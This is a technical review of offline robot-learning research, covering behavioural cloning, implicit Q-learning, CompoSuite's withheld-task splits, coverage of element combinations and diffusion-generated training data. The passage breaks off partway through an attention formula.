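# Why offline agents fail on unseen task compositions: evidence from robot manipulation benchmarks

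## Offline agents, task suites and what counts as an unseen composition

Robot manipulation is the branch of robotics concerned with moving objects, usually with an arm and gripper, in tasks such as grasping, pushing, stacking and opening drawers. Roboticists call the program that controls the arm a policy, and it is now often a neural network. At each moment the policy takes in the state of the world (joint angles and object positions, or camera images) and outputs an action, which is a small motor command. An offline agent is a policy that learns only from recorded behaviour. It can't try out actions during training, so it must extrapolate to situations the recordings don't cover.

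Developers accept this limit because robot time is expensive, an untrained arm breaks things, and one set of recordings can serve many experiments. Policies run into difficulty when a task combines parts that the recordings show only separately. *Same Scene, Different Task* (Yang, Na and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. A robot has demonstrations of putting a yellow cube on a yellow plate and a green cube on a green plate, and is then told to put the yellow cube on the green plate. The demonstrations include both objects and the action, but policies that do well on the demonstrated pairs often fail on the new one. Researchers have built several benchmark suites to find out why, and have reached different answers.

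### What an offline agent learns from

An offline agent's training data is a long list of transitions, each containing a state, the action the robot took, the state that followed, and a reward, which is a number that scores how well the task is going. Hussing, Mendez-Mendez and colleagues (2023) write this as the tuple (s, a, s′, r) in *Robotic Manipulation Datasets for Offline Compositional Reinforcement Learning*. In their simulated data, a state is 93 numbers, including the positions and speeds of the joints, the locations of the object, obstacle and goal, and a code for the current task. An action is eight numbers: seven target joint angles and a gripper command. The reward for a pick-and-place task rises in stages as the gripper reaches the object, grasps it, lifts it and nears the target.

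Behavioural cloning (BC) needs only the recorded states and actions, and uses supervised learning to train a policy π to predict the action a from the state s. Training minimises the average of ‖π(s) − a‖, the distance between the predicted and recorded actions, over all recorded pairs. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, that if the distance is squared error, the best prediction is the average of the demonstrations, even when they are incompatible. If half the demonstrators steer left round an obstacle and half steer right, the average goes straight into it. Many newer policies sample from a learned distribution of actions for this reason.

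Offline reinforcement learning (offline RL) also uses the rewards. It looks for the policy with the largest expected total reward, E[Σ γᵗrₜ], where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. It usually does this by learning a value function Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward that will follow if the robot takes action a in state s, and then preferring actions with high values. The resulting policy can be better than the behaviour in the recordings. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of recombination in which a cooking robot has data on one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers, and could probably learn to make an onion and carrot soup with no new data.

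To do better than the recordings, an agent has to act differently from them, but the recordings hold no outcomes for actions that nobody took. If the value function overrates such an action, nothing in the data corrects it, and a policy that seeks high values will tend to pick that action. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) addresses this by lowering the value estimates for actions outside the data. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids evaluating those actions while it learns values. It estimates how good the better recorded actions are, then clones the recorded actions with more weight on the valuable ones. Gao and colleagues note that no method in this family creates evidence for outcomes absent from the data.

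A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy built on a network pretrained on images and text. It takes in camera images and a written instruction, and its final layers output a short sequence of robot actions, called a chunk. Developers commonly fine-tune it on demonstrations from the target robot, using a BC-style objective. A VLA trained this way is also an offline agent, though pretraining gives it a much richer starting point.

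### Why small errors grow

Once the robot is running, the policy's own actions determine which states come next. A slightly wrong action leaves the gripper a centimetre from where a demonstrator would have had it. Competent demonstrators rarely put the gripper there, so the recordings contain little data about that position. The policy's next action is therefore less reliable and takes the gripper further away.

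Levine and colleagues give the standard bound for BC. If a policy makes a mistake with probability ε in states like the recorded ones, and the task takes H decisions (the horizon), the expected number of mistakes can grow with H²ε, because after a first mistake the policy may be wrong at every remaining step. If an expert could also label the states that the policy reaches, the bound would fall to Hε. Leaving out a constant, an error rate of one in a thousand over 500 decisions gives 250 mistakes without those extra labels and half a mistake with them. This is a worst case, and many cloned policies do far better.

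Imitation errors can be worse for robots than for programs that choose among discrete options. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that in some control systems, the error of a smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the horizon, even though the system itself damps disturbances. The proof covers any method that learns only from expert recordings, including offline RL. Plain BC avoids this growth if the demonstrations cover the states widely enough, and in the paper's simulations, policies that sample actions and commit to chunks of them performed better. The theorem establishes that such systems exist, but how closely a particular arm and gripper resemble them remains open.

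In an unseen composition, an unfamiliar pairing of arm and object may put the robot outside the recorded states before it has made any mistake.

### Task suites and the arithmetic of combinations

A multi-task manipulation suite is a set of related tasks, usually in a simulator, together with recorded data and a rule for which tasks to keep out of training. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, define a task by a distribution of starting states, an instruction and a success function, which scores a whole attempt as 1 or 0. The success rate is the share of attempts scored 1. With 20 attempts per task, which is common, one lucky grasp raises the rate by five percentage points.

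Suite designers build tasks by varying a few factors independently. For example, a task might be the tuple (Jaco arm, hollow box, doorway in front of the object, push). Each entry is an element, meaning one value of one factor. A suite with k factors and n values for each has nᵏ tasks. CompoSuite, a simulated benchmark with four arms, four objects, four obstacles and four objectives, has 4⁴ = 256 tasks.

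That number is manageable in simulation, but it quickly becomes unmanageable as steps or options are added. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, had a simulated robot pick one of four objects, put it into one of four containers and press one of four buttons. They generated 300 demonstrations for each of the 64 tasks, 19,200 in all. One more step with four options would raise the total to 76,800, and ten values on each of five axes would require 100,000 demonstrations even at one per task. So every training set leaves combinations out, and it matters which ones.

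### The generalisation gap and coverage

An unseen composition is a test task whose parts all occur in the training data, but never in that combination or order. The generalisation gap is the success rate on training tasks minus the success rate on unseen tasks. A policy with success rates of 90% and 30% has a gap of 60 points. The gap means little without the two rates. When Hussing and colleagues trained a BC agent on recordings from a policy that was still learning, the agent scored 0% on both sets, for a gap of zero.

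Wang and colleagues measure a related gap, the difference in training loss between unseen and seen instructions, and prove an upper bound on it with three terms. The first grows when individual elements are rarer in training than in testing. The second grows when familiar elements appear in unfamiliar combinations. The third accounts for any differences between training and testing in the states and actions that follow from a given instruction. Showing the agent every element at least once therefore addresses only part of the problem.

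Coverage gives a way to count unfamiliar combinations of elements. Coverage of order t is the share of all valid t-element combinations that occur in the training set. Order 1 counts single elements, order 2 counts pairs, and so on up to order k, which counts whole tasks. The definition comes from software testing, where engineers look for faults that appear only when particular settings occur together. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) applied it to training data.

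Take three arms and three objects, and suppose that a laboratory records only the diagonal:

| | Box | Plate | Dumbbell |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIWA arm | recorded | unseen | unseen |
| Jaco arm | unseen | recorded | unseen |
| Panda arm | unseen | unseen | recorded |

All six elements occur, so coverage of order 1 is 100%. Three of the nine pairs occur, so coverage of order 2 is 33%, and the six empty cells are unseen compositions. Deleting the Panda recording leaves seven empty cells, but only two of them, IIWA with plate and Jaco with box, count as unseen compositions, because the other five involve an arm or an object that is missing from the remaining recordings.

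Adding a third axis shows why the order of coverage matters. With three obstacles, the nine tasks become 27, which contain 27 different pairs (arm with object, arm with obstacle, object with obstacle). Each task contains three pairs, so nine well-chosen tasks can contain every pair exactly once. Coverage is then complete at order 2 but only a third at order 3. Wang and colleagues used this design with four values per axis, so 16 of their 64 tasks together contain every pair. A test task left out of such a set is new only as a triple, whereas one left out of a diagonal set is new in at least two of its three pairs. Both are unseen compositions, but there is no reason to expect them to be equally hard.

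Cody and colleagues found some evidence that pairs matter in a much simpler problem. They trained an image classifier on upright handwritten digits and tested it on digits rotated by 45 degrees. Its accuracy was 49% on images whose feature pairs had all occurred in training and 18% on images with at least one new pair. This is a reason to count pairs in robot data but little more, because classifying digits is very different from controlling a robot and the researchers chose the features.

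### What the suites recombine

The table describes the simplest kind of recombination, the kind CompoSuite tests, where the elements being recombined all belong to one task. The arm, object, obstacle and objective are all present at once, and every action depends on all of them. When a Jaco arm pushes a plate, for example, each action must suit both the arm and the plate's shape.

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) recombines goal arrangements instead. Each goal is a complete state, such as a table with every cube in a specified place, with no list of elements and no instruction. The recordings are unlabelled trajectories that were not aimed at that goal. An agent may have recordings of moving one cube at a time and face a goal that requires moving two in one go, which it can reach only by stitching, or joining parts of different trajectories. Coverage here depends mostly on which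 states the recordings visit, so counting pairs of elements is a less natural measure.

Skills can also be combined in sequence. *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses RoboCombine to train policies on 50 atomic skills, each recorded separately, and test them in simulation on 19 two-step commands of the form "do this, then that". An attempt succeeds only if the robot finishes both steps in the right order. Unlike the arm and the plate, the two skills interact only when the first ends and the second has to begin from whatever state the first has left behind.

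A suite can also recombine scenes and instructions. In the LIBERO experiments and Yang and colleagues' work with coloured cubes, the camera shows a familiar scene, but the instruction asks for something the demonstrations never paired with it. This category overlaps with recombined elements, since cube colour and plate colour would also fit the table above. The difference is that if each scene always came with the same task in training, a policy could fit the demonstrations from the images and largely ignore the instructions.

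A new object or motion is a different kind of novelty from an unseen composition. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, whose taxonomy starts from a base task such as putting a carrot on a plate, list replacing the carrot with a zucchini as one type of change and going from "pick bottle" to "rotate bottle" as another. They separate both from switching to a different object already in the scene, and they leave reordering subtasks out of the taxonomy. *Gen2Act* (2024), a method that generates video to guide a robot, has separate test categories for object types and motion types that are absent from the robot data. These tests lower order-1 coverage, which an unseen composition leaves intact. Whether an element is new depends on the training set, so a Panda arm can be familiar in one and new in another. Pretraining complicates this further, because "unseen" in *Gen2Act* refers only to the robot recordings,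 and the video model's web training data may well have included the object.

### Candidate explanations

Five explanations for the failures recur in this literature. The simplest is that the recordings contain too few of the combinations for any method to learn how the parts interact. If so, recording better-chosen combinations should help even when the total amount of data stays the same. Another is that the architecture is unsuitable. An ordinary network mixes all its inputs together, so it may not separate what it learns about an arm from the object the arm was holding. If so, a network with a separate module for each element should do better on the same data.

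The long-horizon explanation attributes failure mainly to the number of decisions a task requires, for the reasons set out by Levine and colleagues and by Simchowitz and colleagues. It predicts that agents fail on long tasks even when every combination in them is familiar.

Yang and colleagues point to a vision shortcut, in which the robot relies on the scene instead of the instruction. The sign of this would be a robot that competently carries out the old task after receiving a new instruction. Zhang and colleagues point to unfamiliar handoff states, where a skill that works from its usual starting position fails when it has to start where another skill stopped. Any of the five explanations could be right for one suite and wrong for another. Several could also apply at once, since a long task has more handoffs and thin coverage makes a shortcut easier to learn.

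## CompoSuite: withholding combinations of robot, object, obstacle and objective

CompoSuite is the easiest suite for telling what an agent has and hasn't seen, because its designers built all 256 tasks from the same 16 elements. Its results mainly help assess two of the five explanations, thin coverage and an unsuitable architecture. Every attempt has the same limit of 500 decisions, no task involves chaining separately trained skills, and the agents in these experiments receive no images or written instructions, so long horizons, unfamiliar handoff states and vision shortcuts can't explain much of the difference between one CompoSuite result and another.

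### Tasks and recordings

The four arms are KUKA's IIWA, Kinova's Jaco and Gen3, and Franka's Panda. All have seven joints and the same two-finger gripper, but they differ in size and joint layout. Actions in CompoSuite are target joint angles, so a command that puts the Jaco's gripper above a box will put the Panda's somewhere else.

The objects need different grasps. The gripper can take a box from above, but it has to hold a hollow box by one edge and approach a dumbbell or a plate from the side. The obstacle is a wall or a doorway between the robot and the object, a wall between the object and the goal, or nothing. The objectives are to pick the object up and place it in a second bin, push it there, drop it in a trash can or put it on a shelf. The designers chose these elements so that a policy for one task is very unlikely to solve another.

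Hussing and colleagues recorded all 256 tasks at four levels of quality, with one million transitions per task at each level, or about a billion in all. For the expert level, they trained a policy to 90% success on every task, then stored 2,000 attempts of 500 steps each. The medium level comes from a policy with 30% success, and the medium-replay level is a sample of the attempts a policy made while training towards that 30%. For the warmstart level, they trained a separate agent on each task for a million steps and kept its attempts, about 1% of which succeeded. The first release, in 2023, had data from a random policy instead of warmstart. Hussing and colleagues replaced that data in 2024 because a random policy would never grasp the object, so its recordings would show only the first moments of each task.

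Each recorded state includes a task code of 16 on/off entries, four of which are on, one each for the arm, object, obstacle and objective. The agent needs this code because the rest of the state gives the object's position and orientation but not its shape, and doesn't distinguish the wall from the doorway, which stand in the same place.

### Implicit Q-learning

Hussing and colleagues trained four agents on these recordings: BC and IQL, each with an ordinary network and with a modular one. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduced IQL, which is designed to learn values without evaluating unrecorded actions by using an expectile, a statistic of the recorded ones.

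An expectile is a lopsided average. The ordinary average of a set of numbers x is the value m that minimises the sum of the squared differences (x − m)². An expectile minimises the same sum, but with each squared difference multiplied by τ when x is above m and by 1 − τ when it is below, so a τ above 0.5 moves m towards the highest number. Suppose the recordings contain two equally common actions for some state, one with a value of 0 and the other with a value of 1. Their average value is 0.5, and their expectile at τ = 0.7, the setting in Hussing and colleagues' experiments, is 0.7. Kostrikov and colleagues proved that as τ approaches 1, the expectile approaches the value of the best recorded action, which here is 1.

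IQL learns two value functions. V(s) is the expectile of Q(s, a) over the actions recorded in state s, and Q(s, a) is trained to match r + γV(s′), the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The expectile is taken only over actions, while Q averages over each action's possible outcomes. Otherwise, an action that once succeeded by luck would look as good as one that always succeeds. Because V and Q are each trained on the other, the value of a good final move spreads back to earlier states, which lets IQL stitch together parts of different recordings.

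The policy then learns by weighted cloning, copying each recorded action with weight exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))), where β controls how strongly it favours better actions. In the two-action example, with β = 3 as in Hussing and colleagues' experiments, the good action gets a weight of about 2.5 and the bad one about 0.12, so the policy copies the good action about 20 times as strongly.

When all the recorded actions in a state are about equally good, as they often will be in expert data, IQL gives each a weight close to 1 and does nearly the same thing as BC. And if no CompoSuite recording shows an IIWA arm holding a plate, IQL's networks can only extrapolate from other tasks.

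### A network with one module per element

*Learning Modular Neural Network Policies for Multi-Task and Multi-Robot Transfer* (2016) introduced the idea of splitting a policy into robot modules and task modules, training them together on several robot–task pairs, and joining them in new pairs. Some new pairs worked immediately, while others needed more training, for which the joined modules were a good starting point.

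Hussing and colleagues use a version of the network with four axes and 16 modules, one per element. To push a hollow box past a doorway with a Jaco arm, the network runs four modules in order. The doorway module takes in the obstacle's position and outputs a short list of numbers. The hollow-box module combines that list with the object's position and outputs another list. The push module does the same with the goal's position. The Jaco module combines the result with the arm's joint readings and outputs the eight-number action. To do the same task with an IIWA arm, the network would swap only the last module.

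The ordinary network has two hidden layers of 256 units, or about 92,000 weights, and every recording adjusts all of them. In the modular network, each recording adjusts only the modules its task uses, so only IIWA recordings adjust the IIWA module. This keeps recordings of other arms from interfering with what the module learns, but a module that appears in few training tasks will have learned to work with only a few other modules.

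### Three ways to withhold tasks

In the uniform split, the agent trains on 224 randomly chosen tasks and is tested on the other 32. The restricted split focuses on one element, such as the IIWA arm. The agent trains on 56 tasks, only one of which uses that arm, and is tested on the 63 remaining IIWA tasks. In the compositional split, the agent trains on expert recordings for 76 tasks and weaker recordings for 148, and is again tested on 32 tasks with no recordings. Each of the 16 elements appears in 19 of the 76 expert tasks.

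All three splits have complete coverage of order 1, so every test task is an unseen composition. At higher orders they are far apart. CompoSuite has 96 possible pairs of elements and 256 possible triples. Each triple occurs in four tasks, which differ only on the remaining axis, so it disappears from a uniform training set only if all four land among the 32 test tasks. The probability of that is

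(32 × 31 × 30 × 29) / (256 × 255 × 254 × 253) ≈ 0.0002.

Across all 256 triples, the expected number missing from the training set is 0.05, so about 19 in 20 uniform splits include every triple in training. A test task in these splits is therefore almost always new only in its full combination of four elements. On average, the training set also includes 10.5 of the 12 tasks that differ from the test task in a single element.

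In the restricted split, the IIWA could form 12 pairs with the other elements, but its one training task contains only three of them. That task also contains just three of the 48 triples that involve the IIWA. The test tasks differ from it by varying amounts:

| Other elements that differ from the only IIWA training task | Test tasks | Pairs with the IIWA that occur in training, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
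| One | 9 | 2 |
| Two | 27 | 1 |
| Three | 27 | 0 |

For 27 of the 63 test tasks, the training data never pair the IIWA with the task's object, obstacle or objective. A single coverage figure for the training set would hide this, because the 56 training tasks still contain about 90% of all 96 pairs. Almost all the missing pairs involve the IIWA, which is the arm being tested.

A split can also fall between these extremes. For example, withholding only the 16 tasks that combine the Panda arm with the wall in front of the object would remove one pair and the eight triples that contain it from training. Each withheld task would then have exactly one unseen pair among its six.

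### Results with 224 training tasks

The table gives success rates in per cent, first on training tasks and then on unseen ones. The first three rows use the uniform split and the last uses the compositional split.

| Recordings | BC | IQL | Modular BC | Modular IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 87 / 73 | 65 / 68 | 97 / 88 | 90 / 86 |
| Medium | 24 / 21 | 30 / 24 | 28 / 22 | 47 / 38 |
| Medium-replay | 0 / 0 | 10 / 9 | 0 / 0 | 9 / 9 |
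| Expert for 76 tasks, warmstart for 148 | 29 / 7 | 18 / 7 | 35 / 17 | 30 / 18 |

With expert data, modular BC solved 88% of tasks for which it had no recordings, nine points below its rate on training tasks, and even ordinary BC solved 73%. These results don't fit the claim in Hussing and colleagues' abstract that current methods are "unable to extract the compositional structure to generalize to unseen tasks". They fit much better with the paper's later, narrower claim that these agents need a large amount of data from varied combinations of every element.

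In CompoSuite's earlier experiments, agents that practised in the simulator mostly adapted to the particular combination in each unseen task. This is some evidence against one defence of the abstract. A defender could argue that the uniform split hardly requires recombination, because an agent trained on ten or eleven close relatives of a test task might succeed by behaving as it would in one of them. For each unseen task, CompoSuite compared the agent's success with that of the policy from a related training task that did best on it. The policy's success accounted for only 19% of the variation in the agent's success for an ordinary network and 3% for a modular one. Giving agents the wrong code for the arm, object or objective also sharply reduced their success. A wrong obstacle code did much less harm, especially to the ordinary network, which seems to have learned a route that roughly suited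 several obstacles.

The modular network's 15-point advantage over ordinary BC on unseen tasks may depend partly on how the expert data was collected. Hussing and colleagues recorded that data from a single policy with the same modular architecture, trained on all 256 tasks, including those they later withheld. The modular student therefore imitates a teacher that also computes its actions with one module per element, joined in the same order. Human demonstrators, or separate policies for each task, might not produce behaviour that divides so neatly by element. The advantage could be smaller with such data, but this experiment doesn't show by how much.

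### Results when an element appears in one training task

Hussing and colleagues ran the restricted split on expert data for one element from each axis. They took these elements from the original benchmark, whose designers had mostly picked ones that agents learned easily, so that low scores would reflect poor transfer and not a hard arm or object. Success rates are again given for training tasks first, then unseen tasks.

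| Element with one training task | BC | IQL | Modular BC | Modular IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIWA arm | 95 / 2 | 70 / 3 | 98 / 11 | 95 / 18 |
| Pick-and-place | 88 / 6 | 64 / 7 | 97 / 13 | 93 / 16 |
| Hollow box | 92 / 8 | 69 / 11 | 97 / 25 | 97 / 14 |
| Wall in front of the object | 88 / 2 | 64 / 2 | 99 / 10 | 96 / 4 |

For the IIWA, ordinary BC has a generalisation gap of 93 points and a test success rate of 2%, equivalent to about one of the 63 test tasks. The modular networks do better in every row, but their best result is 25%. Both architectures perform far worse than they do with 224 tasks, so coverage is the more important of the two explanations here.

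Hussing and colleagues don't break the scores down by how much each test task differs from the training task, so it is less clear how large a difference the agents can handle. Modular IQL's 18% with the IIWA is about 11 tasks. Nine test tasks differ from the training task in only one element, so an agent that solved little beyond those nine would score about the same. Modular BC's 25% on the hollow box is about 16 tasks, so it must have solved some that differ in two or more elements.

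The online experiments do include a partial breakdown by robot, object and obstacle. CompoSuite trained an ordinary network on 56 tasks, only one of them pick-and-place. On the other pick-and-place tasks, the network succeeded 30% of the time when the arm was the same as in that one task and 3% of the time when it wasn't. Sharing the object mattered far less, with 14% success when it was the same and 8% when it wasn't, and the figures for the obstacle were identical. This fits the fact that actions are joint angles, since much of what the network learns about moving one arm can carry over to other tasks with that arm but is of little use for a different arm.

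On that account, the wall should be easier than the IIWA, but ordinary BC scored 2% on both. The doorway may be part of the reason. It stands exactly where the wall does but requires the arm to avoid the opposite region of space, so what an agent learns from doorway tasks could mislead it on wall tasks. Nobody has tested this.

The restricted and uniform splits are also hard to compare directly. The restricted split confines an element to one task, but it also cuts the number of training tasks from 224 to 56, and Hussing and colleagues didn't test offline agents on 56 uniformly chosen tasks. The online experiments suggest that the smaller number matters a great deal by itself. With 224 random training tasks, a modular network solved 88% of unseen tasks and an ordinary one solved 41%. With 56, they solved 8% and 18%. On average, a random set of 56 tasks contains all but one or two of the 96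 pairs but only about 63% of the triples, so covering nearly all the pairs was not enough for those agents. When only one of the 56 tasks was pick-and-place, the scores on pick-and-place fell further, to 1% and 9%.

The comparison is imperfect because the online agents had not mastered their training tasks, which must account for some of their failures on unseen tasks. Even so, it means that the fall from 73% to 2% for ordinary BC probably comes from two kinds of missing data, though how much each contributes is unknown. A run with 56 uniform tasks and expert recordings would show this and take little effort.

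Online, the modular network did worse than the ordinary one when trained on 56 random tasks. When the designers used only IIWA tasks, 32 of them for training, it solved 12% of the unseen tasks, while the ordinary network solved 49%. They attribute this to each module having too few tasks to learn from. Offline, the modular agents beat the ordinary ones in every restricted setting. The expert recordings may explain this reversal, since they let each module learn from successful behaviour, but the teacher was also modular, and that may also explain it.

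### Weaker recordings

On the medium recordings, ordinary BC reaches 24% success on training tasks, roughly matching the 30% of the policy that made the recordings. Modular IQL reaches 47% on training tasks and 38% on unseen ones, so it improves on that policy, as offline RL is meant to, even on combinations it has never seen. The improvement also depends on the architecture, because IQL with an ordinary network reaches only 30% on training tasks and 24% on unseen ones.

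IQL is also the only method to succeed at all on the medium-replay data, though its success rate is low, at about 10%. Those recordings mix good and bad attempts at the same task, so IQL's weighting can favour the actions that led to a grasp over those that missed.

Both ordinary agents score only 7% on unseen tasks when trained on the mixed expert and warmstart data, compared with 21% and 24% when trained on the medium data. Yet the recordings in the two datasets succeed at nearly the same average rate. For the mixed data this is about 31% over the 224 tasks, if the expert recordings succeed 90% of the time and the warmstart ones 1%. Hussing and colleagues suggest that the ordinary agents learn something like an average policy and don't specialise to each task.

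Another reason IQL doesn't help is that each task in the mixed data has only expert recordings or only warmstart ones. IQL compares actions recorded in the same state, and the state includes the task code. For a warmstart task, nearly all the recorded actions are poor, so up-weighting the best of them yields a slightly less poor policy. To do better, the agent would have to carry over good behaviour from the expert tasks, which depends on how well the network generalises, not on the weighting. Modular BC and modular IQL score almost the same on unseen tasks, 17% and 18%.

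Hussing and colleagues read the modular networks' higher scores as a sign that their modules learn to solve parts of tasks and reuse them. The training scores are weak evidence for this. An agent that solved all 76 expert tasks and none of the 148 warmstart tasks would score 34%, and modular BC scored 35%, so it may have learned the expert tasks well and transferred almost nothing to the others. The 17% on unseen tasks is better evidence, since it's more than twice the ordinary networks' score.

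In the mixed data, poor recordings have a different effect from missing ones. If the expert tasks were otherwise selected at random, they alone would contain about three quarters of all triples, more than 56 random tasks would. But BC also imitates the warmstart recordings, so two thirds of the data it learns from show failure.

### How far to trust the scores

Hussing and colleagues evaluated each agent with one attempt per task and three random seeds. Each seed changed the choice of training tasks, the network's starting weights and the order of the data. They argue that three seeds are enough because each score averages over many tasks. That is reasonable for the 224 training tasks, but with only 32 test tasks, one lucky attempt moves a seed's score by three points. Three seeds give 96 attempts, so the standard error on BC's 73% is four or five points. The collapse in the restricted split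 is far too large to be noise, but the order of modular BC and modular IQL on unseen expert tasks (88% and 86%) is uncertain. Several of the restricted scores are also uncertain. For example, modular BC's 11% on the IIWA has a standard deviation of 11 points across seeds.

One attempt per task also gives no usable success rate for any individual task, so the data can't show which combinations are hard. An attempt counts as a success if the robot is in a successful state at any moment, so a robot that puts a plate on the shelf and then knocks it off is still scored as successful.

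The agents also have an easier problem than a robot with a camera would, because they receive exact positions and a code that names every element. A robot with a camera would have to recognize that the object on the table is a dumbbell. The modular network gets more help, because its designers decided which part of the state goes to which module. Its 88% shows that a network with the right structure built in can recombine elements when coverage is dense. It doesn't show whether a network could discover that structure. Hussing and colleagues acknowledge that their observations expose the structure and that the tasks are simulated and limited to four axes.

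With an ordinary network, IQL solved only 65% of its expert training tasks, against 87% for BC. It did slightly better on unseen tasks (68%), so its trouble there lies in learning the tasks in the first place. Lack of training time doesn't seem to be the cause, since IQL had six times as many updates as BC. Apart from the batch size, Hussing and colleagues left the settings at their software library's defaults, and IQL is sensitive to settings. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) lists five changes to IQL's implementation that each lowered its total return by 14% to 17%. The most harmful was leaving out reward normalisation, which rescales rewards to a standard range.

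Hussing and colleagues list no reward normalisation among their settings, and a rough calculation suggests that this could matter. A reward of up to 1 at every step with γ = 0.99 gives values of up to 100. With β = 3, IQL's cloning weight reaches its cap of 100 once Q exceeds V by about 1.5, so an error of 1.5% of the full range is enough to make the policy copy an ordinary action 100 times as strongly as it should. Better settings might well raise IQL's scores throughout, and CQL's too. CQL got 0% everywhere, even on its training tasks with expert data, which more likely reflects a poor configuration than anything about recombination.

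### Behavioural cloning against offline reinforcement learning

In CompoSuite, BC beats IQL on expert data, but IQL usually beats BC on weaker data. Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found a different pattern in Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games that generate new levels from a random seed. They recorded a million transitions from 200 levels of each game and tested agents on 100 new ones. BC beat every other offline method they tried, including IQL and CQL, on both the training levels and the new ones, even when half of the data came from a policy with only half the expert's score.

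They checked their implementations by training and testing on a single level. With mixed-quality data, the offline RL methods matched or beat BC on most games in this setting, as earlier work would predict. The advantage vanished when the data came from many levels. They attribute this to offline RL being conservative about actions absent from the data, which leads to poor default behaviour in unfamiliar states, while BC acts as it would in the most similar training state.

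CompoSuite's medium data count against this as a general rule. They also come from hundreds of different tasks, yet modular IQL beat modular BC by 16 points on the unseen ones. The difference in data quality may explain the conflicting results. Mediratta and colleagues' mixed data had about three quarters of the expert's score, so imitating all of it worked reasonably well. CompoSuite's medium policy failed 70% of the time, so there was much more to gain from selecting the better actions. The tests also differ in what is new to the agent. A Procgen level has a new layout and appearance, and the agent gets no information about how it relates to earlier levels, whereas a CompoSuite test task comes with a code made of familiar entries. In both studies, IQL struggles to fit data from many environments at once. In CompoSuite, it reaches 65% success on the training tasks with expert data.

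CompoSuite's uniform and restricted splits differ in both the variety and the amount of data (224 million transitions against 56 million), so comparing them cannot separate the two effects. Mediratta and colleagues also tested each effect separately in Procgen. When they kept the total at a million transitions and raised the number of levels from 200 to as many as 100,000, scores on new levels rose significantly. When they kept 200 levels and recorded up to ten times as much data, scores barely changed and the generalisation gap stayed about the same. If CompoSuite behaves like Procgen, the number of different combinations matters much more than having a million transitions for each one.

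Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, dispute the idea that pessimism itself hurts offline RL in new situations. They studied a simulated two-joint arm reaching for the centre of a circle. Its shoulder was at one of four points on the circle, 90 degrees apart, in training and anywhere on the circle in testing. The right behaviour is the same from every point, apart from the rotation. They trained networks to reproduce value estimates that were deliberately too low. When the estimates were too low by the same pattern at all four points, the arm performed nearly as well as possible from new points, even with errors ten times the highest achievable return. When the pattern differed between the four points, performance from new points was never better than with a shared pattern, and it fell as the errors grew. They also proved, for idealised, infinitely wide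 networks, that a mildly pessimistic value function with the wrong pattern can generalise worse than an extremely pessimistic one with the right pattern.

In offline RL, the recordings determine where the value estimates are too low, so uneven coverage produces uneven pessimism. CompoSuite's restricted split is very uneven, with one task for the IIWA and 55 for the other arms, and by this argument a less cautious version of IQL would not necessarily do better on it. Weltevrede and colleagues recommend rotating the recorded states and training the policy to act consistently across the rotated copies, which worked better in their tests with IQL and CQL than adding the copies to the training data. No such simple transformation turns a recording of a Jaco into a recording of an IIWA, and *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control* (2025) instead trains a model to generate the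 data for missing CompoSuite tasks.

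## CompoSuite: generating the missing training data

When recording most of the combinations is too expensive, researchers can generate the missing data instead. In *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control*, first released in December 2025 and published in May 2026, Pham, Hussing and colleagues train a generative model on recordings of some tasks, use it to produce artificial transitions for the others, and train policies on those transitions.

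Earlier work had generated robot data for tasks that already had recordings. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Experience Replay*, trained a model on the data for one task and produced five million more transitions of the same kind. Offline RL agents trained only on the generated data matched agents trained on the original. On one simulated walking task, 3% of the original data was enough to come close to the full result. A multi-task method in *Diffusion Model is an Effective Planner and Data Synthesizer* (2023) needs a few example trajectories from the target task before it can generate more. An unseen composition has neither recorded data nor example trajectories.

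### How the generator works

In this setting, a transition is a list of 164 numbers: 77 for the state, eight for the action, one for the reward, 77 for the next state and one for whether the attempt has ended. The task code goes into the model separately.

The generator is a diffusion model, which learns to generate transitions by removing noise from recorded ones. Training adds random noise of size σ to every number in a recorded transition x and trains a network to recover x. The loss is the squared distance between the network's guess and x, so the best guess is the average of all the clean transitions that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by their probability. Suppose one of the numbers is 1 in half the recordings and −1 in the other half, and its noisy value is 0.5. When σ is 80, the noisy value gives almost no information about the original, so the best guess is almost exactly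 0. When σ is 0.5, the best guess is 0.96, because −1 would rarely produce a noisy value of 0.5.

To generate a new transition, the model starts with pure noise at σ = 80 and removes it over 128 steps, each moving the sample slightly towards the network's current prediction. Early predictions are averages of many possible transitions, but as the noise shrinks, the sample settles on one plausible transition. This avoids a problem with plain BC, which can average two good actions into a bad one.

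The task code for an unseen composition combines familiar entries in a new way, so the result depends on how the network handles new combinations. Pham and colleagues split the 164 numbers into 11 pieces. Four describe the arm, object, obstacle and goal in the current state, four describe them in the next state, and three are the action, the reward and the end marker. A small network called an encoder turns each piece into a token, a list of 416 numbers. Every element has its own encoder, so plate readings and dumbbell readings go through different encoders. Matching decoders turn the finished tokens back into readings.

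Between encoding and decoding, the tokens pass through eight transformer layers, where attention lets them exchange information. For tokens i and j, a layer computes the weight

αᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d),

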